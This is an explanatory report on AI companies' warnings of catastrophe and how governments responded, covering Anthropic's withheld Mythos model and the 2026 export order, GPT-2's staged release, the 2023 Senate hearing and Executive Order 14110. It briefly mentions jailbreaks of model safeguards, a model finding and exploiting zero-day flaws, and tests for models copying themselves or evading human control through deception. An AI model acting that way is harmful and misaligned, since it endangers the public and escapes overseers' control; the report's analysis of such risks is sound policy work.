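# AI companies' warnings of catastrophe: how governments have responded, and how much of the harm has occurred

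## What counts as a warning, a government response and a realised harm

AI companies have told the public for several years that their own products could do enormous damage. A catastrophic-risk warning is a public statement by an AI developer or its leaders that AI could cause mass death, very large damage or permanent loss of human control. Governments took forceful measures after some of these warnings and did nothing after others. Observers disagree about whether the warnings caused the measures and how much of the harm has happened.

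In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to a consortium of technology companies. *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (InfoQ, 2026) called this step unusual. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had deemed the model too dangerous to release. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, to the general public, alongside a less restricted version for cybersecurity work (*Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both versions, and the company switched them off for all its customers.

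About nine weeks after Anthropic called its model dangerous, a government order took that model's successors off the market. The timing alone does not show that the warning caused the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a narrower explanation. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safety measures should block. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak that led to a harmful result. The warning, the order and any harm therefore need separate evidence.

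### Three kinds of warning

When people hear that a company has warned of catastrophe, most probably think of a forecast. A complete forecast has an event, a probability and a date, but a company can leave any of these out. Anthropic's June statement forecast that someone will likely find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a broad range of what the safeguards block. The event is clear enough and "likely" is a rough probability, but there is no date, so a month or year without such a jailbreak doesn't count against the forecast. Elsewhere Anthropic estimated that, for most of its security partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. This estimate covers the size of an attack but not its probability.

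Even a complete forecast is hard to refute with a single outcome. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 10% chance within ten years, another gives it 1%, and an observer considers them equally likely to be right. If the decade passes without the disaster, the observer should still give the first forecaster about a 48% chance of being right, because both forecasters thought that outcome likely, at 90% and 99%. If the disaster happens, that chance should rise to about 91%. Years without a disaster are therefore weak evidence against a low-probability warning, and they add up only over a long record or across many forecasts from the same source.

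A measured capability is a claim about what a model did in a test, and other people can check it straight away. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had identified thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maintainers. Quartz (2026) relayed the company's claim that the model is better than all but the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting such flaws. Outsiders could disprove these claims by finding that the flaws are trivial or already known, or by running the comparison with human experts and getting a different result.

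They could also accept the measurement but argue that danger depends on uplift, which is how much better people do a dangerous task with an AI model than with the tools they already had. Anthropic made this argument in June, when it said that the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and that other public models could find them too, without any jailbreak. This does not contradict its April claim, because the June argument was about what a narrow jailbreak had got out of a guarded model, but accepting one claim does not commit a reader to the other.

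A precaution is an action that a company takes because it cannot rule out a risk. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has written this kind of step into its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules under which high capability in cyberattack, in biology and chemistry, or in AI self-improvement triggers stronger controls. A precaution rests on a claim about the evidence available at the time, so the absence of a later disaster does not show that the claim was wrong. The claim was wrong if the company could have run a test at the time that would have settled the matter. A company with poor tests can rule out very little, and will look prudent simply because its tests are poor. It therefore helps to ask what result would have led the company to lift the precaution.

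If a company accepts a disadvantage to act on its warning, that is also evidence, though more that the company is sincere than that the warning is true. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks, and says that this policy hurts it with customers. Withholding Mythos Preview was less clearly a sacrifice, because Anthropic set a price for its partners of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), though it also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

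One announcement can contain more than one kind of warning. In April, Anthropic published a measurement and took a precaution because of it. Someone can accept the measurement and still think the precaution was excessive.

### A scale of government response

Government responses differ in how much control passes from the company to the state. From least to most:

- Requests for information. Officials ask, and the company may decline.
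- Voluntary testing. Companies let the government examine a model before release. An executive order of June 2026 works this way: it gives the government 30 days with a model before the developer passes it to other "trusted partners", as Just Security explained in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*.
- Binding reporting. President Biden's executive order of 2023 required developers of powerful models to give the government their safety-test results and details of large computing clusters.
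- Licensing. A company needs a permit before it may release a model. The June 2026 order expressly creates no such scheme.
- Compelled supply. The state orders a company to provide its product or to serve the government ahead of other customers.
- Withdrawal of a product. The state forces a model off the market.
- State ownership. This runs from a minority stake, of the sort that the US government has taken in the chipmaker Intel, to full nationalisation.

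It is better to classify a measure by its effect and note its legal form alongside, because the legal label can mislead. Commerce's letter to Anthropic imposed a licence requirement, but its effect was a withdrawal. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in The Cairo Review, cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to their models, even where that access is called "voluntary".

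Governments also do not have to move up the scale one step at a time. The Cairo Review predicted that the United States would escalate in stages, from visibility to conditional permission and then to close integration with the defence agencies, with nationalisation only as a crisis option. But in June 2026 alone, the administration disclaimed licensing in one document and forced a withdrawal with another.

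A strong government response is also not always protective. A government that compels a developer to supply a model wants more of the model, at least for itself, and may want it because the developer has described it as so powerful. The Cairo Review argued that a laboratory that withholds a model as too consequential for ordinary release has "already conceded the central premise behind state control". If that is right, a warning can increase state control without making anyone safer. The argument shows that a warning gives officials a reason to take control, but not that they acted for that reason.

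### What the three legal powers permit

Three American legal powers recur in disputes between AI companies and the government.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president expand supply with loans, purchases and subsidies, and require companies to accept federal contracts needed for national defence and put them ahead of other work. The Congressional Research Service (2025) told a House committee that Congress let the president's power to requisition property under the Act lapse in 1953.

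A supply-chain-risk designation lets the defence secretary exclude a company from contracts and subcontracts for the military's most sensitive information systems. He must first find in writing that national security requires the exclusion and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The designation does not let him forbid defence contractors from doing other business with the company, as Just Security argued in *What Hegseth's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn't Mean* after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced such a ban.

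The Commerce Department can use an export-control order to require a named company to get a licence before sending a particular technology abroad. The order is sent by private letter and takes effect immediately. It can also apply inside the United States, because the rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's home country.

The limits of all of these are uncertain. Lawfare noted that a second supply-chain statute could shut a company out of all federal contracts, not only defence ones. Lawyers dispute whether typing a question to a model on a remote server amounts to receiving an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal framework plausible on its face, while *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (Harvard Law Review) called that reading "a considerable stretch".

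The Defense Production Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date to 11 December. The stopgap funding law described in GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* runs to the same day, so the Act's powers are probably still in force. A House bill, approved in committee by 41 votes to 0, would renew them for five years but limit compulsory contracts to declared emergencies and disasters.

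Congress wrote none of these laws with an AI company's warnings in mind. The Defense Production Act is about getting the state what it needs. The United States Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system, not the danger a model poses to the public. Just Security observed that Commerce has sent its private letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to China. An official who wanted to act on a company's warning would therefore have to justify the decision in terms of supply, sabotage or foreign access, so the official reason for a measure may reflect the available statute as much as the motive.

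### Four tests of cause

A government measure can be a response to a warning only if it came after the warning. This test is easy to pass because AI companies warn so often that almost any measure comes after some warning, so the comparison has to be between a particular statement and a particular measure. The date the measure was drafted matters more than the date it was signed.

The best evidence that officials cited a warning is the text of an order, a letter or sworn testimony. Finding no citation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the supply-chain statute lets the defence secretary limit what he discloses about his reasons, and export letters go only to the company. A citation can also mislead, because an official who wants to act against a company for some other reason can use the company's own warning as a justification.

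Other causes may explain a government response just as well as a warning does. The usual candidates are an incident, a contract dispute, lobbying and competition with China, and several of these were present in June 2026. Rozenshtein reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, attributed the export-control order to a jailbreak that a trusted partner had demonstrated and that Anthropic had declined to fix. The same article described a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that was already in court. Just Security suggested that industry self-interest explained that month's executive order, since leading developers gain government protection and a say over which firms become "trusted partners". Choosing between such explanations requires a detail that only one of them predicts, such as which company the measure affected, or when.

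A warning can contribute to a government response even when another event triggers it. Officials will be more alarmed by a report of a jailbreak if they already believe that the model behind the safeguards is dangerous, and Anthropic had said publicly in April that it was. In that case, the jailbreak report triggered the measure, but it mattered to officials because of the earlier warning.

If a warning were enough by itself to bring a government response, comparable warnings elsewhere should bring comparable measures. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. That suggests the response depended on something particular to Anthropic, perhaps its feud with the Pentagon or perhaps that it had warned more loudly than its competitors. A warning that fails this test may still have contributed to the response,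 so failing it counts only against the claim that the warning was sufficient.

Governments have taken too few such measures for these tests to yield a probability. The tests can rule out a causal claim, or they can show that a rival explanation fits the facts about equally well. The second result is likely to be common.

### When the harm has not occurred

A realised harm is damage that has happened and that someone has documented. A capability shown in a test does not count, nor does a software flaw that a model finds but nobody exploits. This definition tends to undercount harm, because victims may hide an attack or never notice it. For example, Anthropic's remark in June about harmful results covers only what people had reported to the company.

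If there is no record of a harm that a company warned about, the harm may have been unlikely all along. The best support for this is evidence that people had a capable model with weak safeguards or none, that some of them had a motive to cause the harm, and that it still did not occur.

Safeguards may also have prevented the harm by stopping attackers, or maintainers may have fixed the flaws first. Anyone who has issued a warning can offer this explanation, even if the warning was baseless, so it deserves weight only when backed by specific examples, such as an attempt that a company blocked or a fixed flaw that attackers later tried to use.

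The harm may also not be due yet. A forecast for 2030 cannot be proved wrong in 2026. But a forecaster who gave no date can always say the harm is still to come, which is a good reason to give undated forecasts less weight from the start.

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic's partners use Mythos Preview to find and repair software flaws, shows how hard it is to tell a prevented attack from one that was never going to happen. If no large attack ever hits the partners' software, Anthropic can credit the repairs and its critics can reply that no attack was coming. The lack of an attack would fit both explanations. It would be more informative to compare the partners' software with similar software outside the programme, whose maintainers had no early help. If attackers used AI to break into that software but failed against the partners' software, prevention would be the better explanation.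 If neither was attacked, the repairs would deserve little of the credit, and it would still be unclear whether an attack was unlikely or had just not happened yet.

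## How AI companies have described the danger, 2014 to 2026

Elon Musk and Sam Altman both warned of catastrophe before either ran an AI company. Much of what they and other AI leaders have said since is escalatory safety language, wording that raises the stated danger to the level of weapons, war or extinction. One form is the nuclear comparison, which likens AI to nuclear weapons, their spread or the institutions that control them.

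### What the leaders have said

On 3 August 2014 Musk, then known for the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, wrote that AI was "Potentially more dangerous than nukes" (quoted in Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). He was recommending *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines that surpass human intelligence. He also called on governments to start regulating AI development, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and started xAI in 2023, and by 2026 he was selling AI himself. When his competitors issued new warnings in September 2026, he pointed back to his 2014 post, Denver7 reported.

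In a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He wrote that it was difficult to have strong opinions about whether such machines were ten or a hundred years away. That June, as head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, he told a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The line about great companies sounds like a joke, so it is hard to know how much of the forecast he meant. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, also reported his view that President Obama should commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research.

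In a 2019 interview, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, cited the scale of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, as "the level of ambition we aspire to", according to Fox Business' *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear warfare* (2023). In 2023, Altman and two colleagues proposed an oversight body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. On the comedian Theo Von's podcast in July 2025, Altman mentioned the Manhattan Project again, this time speaking of scientists who look at their creation and ask "What have we done?" Windows Central's *Sam Altman is afraid of OpenAI's GPT-5 creation* said the remarks might mean that OpenAI was about to release a product that could threaten humanity, but acknowledged that Altman had not said what worried him.

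In April 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric at a time when some of them were facing personal attacks (Angelo 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*). The same month Altman called Anthropic's message about Claude Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". He compared it to building a bomb and then selling chosen customers a shelter for $100 million, though he granted that some of the safety concerns were real (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). A company that announces a danger and sells the protection does have a motive to overstate the danger. But OpenAI competes with Anthropic, and Anthropic was offering $100 million in usage credits, not charging that amount.

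Three of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, were already giving warnings at OpenAI, where they co-wrote the 2019 announcement that it would withhold a model called GPT-2. As chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei has likened selling advanced chips to China to supplying North Korea with nuclear weapons. He also warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. That is a warning of large economic harm, not of catastrophe, though public arguments about "AI doom" often confuse the two.

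Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, joined Altman and Amodei in signing a one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023. Microsoft's best-known forecaster is its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, whose predictions Angelo cited alongside Amodei's warning about jobs. Yann LeCun, Meta's most prominent voice on the subject and for many years its chief AI scientist, dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, largely because he thinks today's language models lack basic abilities such as planning and understanding the physical world.

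Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has repeatedly rejected comparisons between AI chips and nuclear technology. In April 2026 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it was crazy to liken chips to enriched uranium and that China could eventually make such chips itself, dev.ua reported. In May he called the comparison between Nvidia's processors and atomic bombs "stupid". According to Tom's Hardware, he argued that a billion people own the processors and that he recommends them to his own family. Nvidia has also complained that "doomers" who scare people hurt America's chances in the AI race, according to TechRadar's *'I don’t like it when doomers are out scaring people'*. By September 2026 Huang was saying that fears of AI were designed to generate cybersecurity business.

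Huang's commercial interest is at least as plain. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) pointed out that he sells more chips if governments restrict AI less. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was talking up his own business but was also "genuinely a techno-optimist". It seems fair to treat the other executives the same way, since each gains from what he says and may still believe it.

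### Five nuclear comparisons and their policies

People who liken AI to nuclear weapons can mean quite different things, and the policy that follows depends on which they mean.

| What the comparison claims | Example | Policy it points to |
|---|---|---|
| AI could do as much harm as nuclear weapons, or more | Musk, 2014 | Safety regulation before the harm occurs |
| Hostile states must not get it | Amodei, on selling chips to China | Export controls |
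| The danger crosses borders, so countries need a shared inspector | Altman and colleagues, 2023 | An international agency |
| The people who build it carry a moral burden | Altman, 2025 | Restraint by the developers themselves |
| States are racing to get it first | Huang, to Joe Rogan | Faster development, perhaps with state support |

Some of these policies conflict. Export controls are meant to exclude China, while an international agency would need China as a member. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports Boudreaux and colleagues' interpretation that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. A government that tries to keep its technological lead while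 inviting rivals into a control regime should expect a similar response.

The race comparison conflicts with the one about harm. If AI is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, there is a case for going slowly, but a state that believes it is in a race has a reason to hurry. Huang made the race comparison in an interview with Joe Rogan, likening competition over AI to the Cold War and the Manhattan Project, according to TechSpot. He has also said that nobody needs atomic bombs and everybody needs AI, a remark that Zuhair, in *“No One Needs Atomic Bombs, Everyone Needs AI,” Says NVIDIA CEO*, presented as an argument for every nation to build its own AI infrastructure. These positions are compatible, because a technology can decide which states are powerful without being a weapon. But if AI creates superpowers, it is harder to explain why selling the chips to a rival is safe. Huang's best answer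 is that China will make them anyway. Amodei argues that China is several years behind and that the United States should keep that lead. They disagree more about how much a delay would matter than about whether China will catch up.

Moral burden, as Altman has expressed it, is the weakest basis for a policy. The question "What have we done?" suggests that scientists should hold back, but in the same 2025 interview he argued that if OpenAI did not move quickly, someone else would (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity as 'this weird emergent thing'*). At the 2019 dinner where he spoke of the Manhattan Project's ambition, he also paraphrased its leader, J. Robert Oppenheimer: "Technology happens because it is possible", according to a profile reprinted by the NZ Herald. If the technology is coming whatever any one developer does, restraint by that developer achieves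 little, and the developer can regret the work and still continue it.

### What scholars use the comparison for

Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for articles, preprints and policy reports in English, then checked their reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear technology, history, strategy or institutions. She excluded works that discussed the nuclear analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing treaties to cover particular uses of AI.

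The 43 works fall into four problem areas:

- The early years of a transformative technology. Several authors study the period between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, when physicists such as Leó Szilárd tried to keep the research secret. One of the works judged that Szilárd had limited or ambiguous success.
- International security. Scholars here mostly reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. Some adapt nuclear deterrence instead. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", for instance, rival states would hold back from seeking dominance because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure.
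- International institutions and agreements. The IAEA is a frequent model, though most of the analyses stress its limits. Some authors would control advanced chips in the way that states control fissile material, since chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain.
- Domestic safety regulation. These authors look to the nuclear power industry and other high-risk sectors. One proposal would require developers to show that certain risks stay below a set threshold before they go ahead, and another adapts the liability rules for nuclear accidents.

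Hatz records serious objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is used throughout the economy. Software is hard to detect and count. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on. There is no agreement about AI's risks comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima, and AI changes faster than institutions can be built. Controlling chips would still leave a gap, because anyone can copy a trained model once it is released, and nothing nuclear can be copied that way. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), Makrehchi similarly argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences but not its physics, and that treaty-style control may be too slow for something that spreads so easily.

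Hatz's main finding is that much of this literature uses the nuclear past in ways that do not require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. Nuclear strategy provides terms for discussing stability between rivals, including where AI differs. Failures such as the Baruch Plan show what to avoid, and a difference between AI and nuclear technology can itself be the lesson. The postwar proposals for international control also make ambitious ideas easier to discuss, because serious people once considered those proposals.

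This defence of the scholarship is reasonable but limited. Hatz selected works by people who had already decided that the nuclear past holds lessons for AI, so they were likely to find uses for it. The review maps those uses and does not test whether any resulting policy would work. The defence also helps company leaders very little. When Musk says that AI may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, or Amodei likens a chip sale to arming North Korea, the comparison works only if the dangers are similar, so the objections about dissimilarity apply fully to them.

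The lack of an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima also matters politically. Samuel Jay, an AI strategist at Metropolitan State University of Denver, told Denver7 that today's warnings remind him of those from Los Alamos scientists before the bomb was dropped. Asked whether people would need to see a disaster before they acted, he answered "Probably". If he is right, companies that warn before any disaster should expect governments to ignore them, which is close to what happened in 2019.

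### GPT-2: a withheld model and no government response

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications". It listed misleading news articles, online impersonation, abusive or faked social-media posts, and spam and phishing. None of these is close to mass death or loss of control, so the announcement was a precaution against ordinary harms rather than a warning of catastrophe.

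OpenAI's February announcement is remembered as more dramatic than it was. It does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", though The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, which argued against withholding the model, described a flurry of media coverage on that theme. OpenAI qualified its claims heavily, writing that good samples usually took a few tries, that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics, and that it sometimes described fires burning under water. The company was not sure that withholding the model was right, and it expected some researchers to be able to reproduce it.

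OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, with versions of 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. It published the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI spaced out the releases to leave time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI also shared the unreleased full model with four research organisations.

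Researchers at Cornell University, one of OpenAI's partners, tested whether people believed GPT-2's text. In one group, 72% of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples. In a later survey, text from the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. OpenAI said the small gain from the 774-million version to the full model made it more inclined to release the full model.

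Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies further trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and generated synthetic propaganda for each ideology. This showed that GPT-2 could be used this way, but not that any extremist group had done so.

Detection proved difficult. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but it estimated that a usable system would need accuracy of 99.9% or more. If one text in a hundred is synthetic, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds will produce mostly false flags. Of 10,000 texts, it would correctly flag 95 synthetic ones and wrongly flag 495 human ones, so about five flags in six would be false. At 99.9% accuracy, about one flag in eleven would be false.

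OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse. It had found people discussing GPT-2 as an aid to spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The full model had also been private for most of those nine months, so the lack of observed misuse is better evidence about the smaller versions, which anybody could download. By August, OpenAI had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most likely, GPT-2 was little help to people who wanted to misuse it. Spammers already had cheaper ways to write spam, and OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely once such models were more reliable and coherent.

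MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers thought the decision a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt. The attention did not hurt OpenAI, and its February post ended with a job advertisement. But a company that only wanted attention had no need to give its model to outside researchers who might have embarrassed it. OpenAI also said in August that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plans. This only partly explains what result would have led the company to lift the precaution, because Middlebury found that extremists could adapt the model and OpenAI published it anyway. OpenAI apparently gave less weight to proof that misuse was possible than to the absence of real cases and the larger models that other groups had already released.

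OpenAI asked very little of governments. It suggested that they monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically, and in a footnote it raised the idea of penalties for misuse. No government restricted GPT-2, required tests of it or required a licence for its release. The closest any government came to responding was a hearing in Congress in June 2019, where OpenAI testified about synthetic media, which includes faked images, audio, video and text.

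The hearing came four months after the announcement, so the announcement could have prompted it, but there is little other evidence that it did. OpenAI's own account describes synthetic text as only one part of the testimony and does not suggest that members of Congress gave GPT-2 as their reason for meeting. Concern about faked video explains the hearing at least as well. Deepfakes already worried the public, and OpenAI had noted in February that some people had proposed penalties for them. Comparable cases also count against a link. A team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of its text generator, Grover, and the AI company Hugging Face decided not to release a large GPT-2 model, but neither decision led to government measures. GPT-2 may have given legislators another example to discuss, but their response would still be only a request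 for information, the lowest step on the scale.

OpenAI's case shows that a company can withhold a model and explain its fears publicly without any government acting. It is weaker evidence of how governments respond to warnings of catastrophe, because OpenAI had warned mainly of spam and fake news.

### Whether the language has become stronger

The leaders' most extreme wording has not become stronger. Altman was already writing about human extinction, the most extreme outcome he could have warned of, in 2015. In September 2026 he said that AI could go "very badly", while Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" warned of "serious" risks. Denver7 chose these short quotations, which may understate the full texts.

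Warnings about particular products have become much stronger. In 2019 OpenAI worried that GPT-2 would help people write fake news. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and warned of cyberattacks that could affect enormous numbers of people. Two announcements from two companies are too few to establish a trend, and the stronger warning is not by itself a sign of exaggeration. GPT-2 made mistakes such as describing fires under water, while Mythos Preview is, by Anthropic's account, an expert hacker, so an honest company would have described it as more dangerous.

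AI executives have also come to describe the dangers as closer. In 2015, Altman said a superhuman machine was perhaps a century away, and he did not propose stopping anything. The executives who spoke in September 2026 called for a slowdown.

Warnings have probably become more frequent, but the evidence is mostly impressionistic. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all issued warnings within days of one another, after a safety researcher's resignation and news of cyberattacks by AI agents. There are also more AI companies than in 2014, and far more reporters covering them. Measuring the trend properly would require collecting everything a fixed group of speakers said in public and having people rate each statement without knowing its year. A file of saved quotations is no substitute, because people save the striking ones. Counting statements by publication date would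 also mislead. Altman's 2019 Manhattan Project remark became news in 2023, and Musk's statement in September 2026 referred to his own post from 2014.

In April 2026, OpenAI's policy chief was asking the industry to tone down its language, but five months later its chief executive was again warning the public about AI.

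## The 2023 extinction statement and the first federal order on AI safety

No government restricted GPT-2 in 2019, but in 2023 the White House ordered the developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests. The order could have been prompted by OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, or by the warnings that AI executives had taken directly to Congress and the president.

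### Altman asks for a licensing agency

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee, alongside the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain capability level. He was more specific in person, as Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing shows. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that could grant and withdraw licences, safety tests that models must pass before release, and audits by independent experts. One of the tests would check whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control.

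Altman said the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence was to measure the computing power used to train them. He would have preferred to go by capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted to spare smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were for models much more powerful than the current ones, and that such models might take a long time to arrive. OpenAI was therefore asking for strict rules on future products that would have burdened it little in 2023.

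Altman's warning was vague, with no particular event, probability or date. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, quoted Altman's 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity's existence and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman answered the question about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what was. Altman replied that he feared the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" and that the technology could go "quite wrong".

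Some senators made the nuclear comparison themselves. Josh Hawley asked whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Lindsey Graham noted that building a nuclear power plant requires a licence and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman agreed that they should. Montgomery did not want a new agency, and IBM preferred rules for particular high-risk uses, with existing regulators in charge.

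Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". He was one of several senators from both parties who supported a new agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules, and Congress did not create the agency.

### A nuclear-style inspector, and a sentence about extinction

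Six days after the hearing, Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They called it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They gave a time frame but, by saying only "conceivable", almost no indication of how likely they thought this was.

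Their best-known proposal was an international authority like the IAEA. It would cover any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how developers deployed their models. It might detect large projects by tracking their use of computing power and energy. Companies would first adopt some of these measures voluntarily, and individual countries would then make them compulsory. The authors also suggested that leading developers could agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grew each year.

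OpenAI considered the risks of existing models similar to those of other internet technologies, and did not want such rules for them. It also did not propose to stop development. Its founders argued that preventing superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

The extinction statement followed on 30 May. It said the whole world should make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, as with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Altman, Demis Hassabis and the prize-winning AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. Dario Amodei and executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories at launch.

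The statement is a single sentence that gives no probability, date or account of how AI might kill everyone. People who put the chance at 1% could sign it as easily as people who put it at 50%, so the signatures show that many experts took the risk seriously but not how large they thought it was. The press release went further than the statement. Its headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", whereas the signatories had only agreed that both deserved to be global priorities.

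The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the statement was a marketing ploy. Saying a product could end humanity advertises its power, and the executives who signed had products to sell. But marketing does not explain why philosophers, physicists, pandemic specialists and other academics signed, since most of them had nothing to gain from OpenAI's sales. The statement did not call for any particular rule, so companies gave up very little by signing it.

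### From voluntary commitments to an executive order

On 21 July Biden announced that seven companies had accepted AI safeguards brokered by his White House, according to PBS NewsHour's *Biden announces AI safeguards after meeting with tech leaders* (2023). The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their promises included testing the security of their models before release, sharing information about managing risks and investing in cybersecurity, according to the privacy group EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as a "bridge to government action" and confirmed that the administration was preparing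 an executive order.

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. Much of it dealt with privacy, discrimination, workers and consumers. The part that bears on catastrophe is section 4.2, which told the Commerce Department to require reports from AI developers within 90 days. It applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines this as a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

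- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against many possible targets;
- evading human control through deception or concealment.

A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

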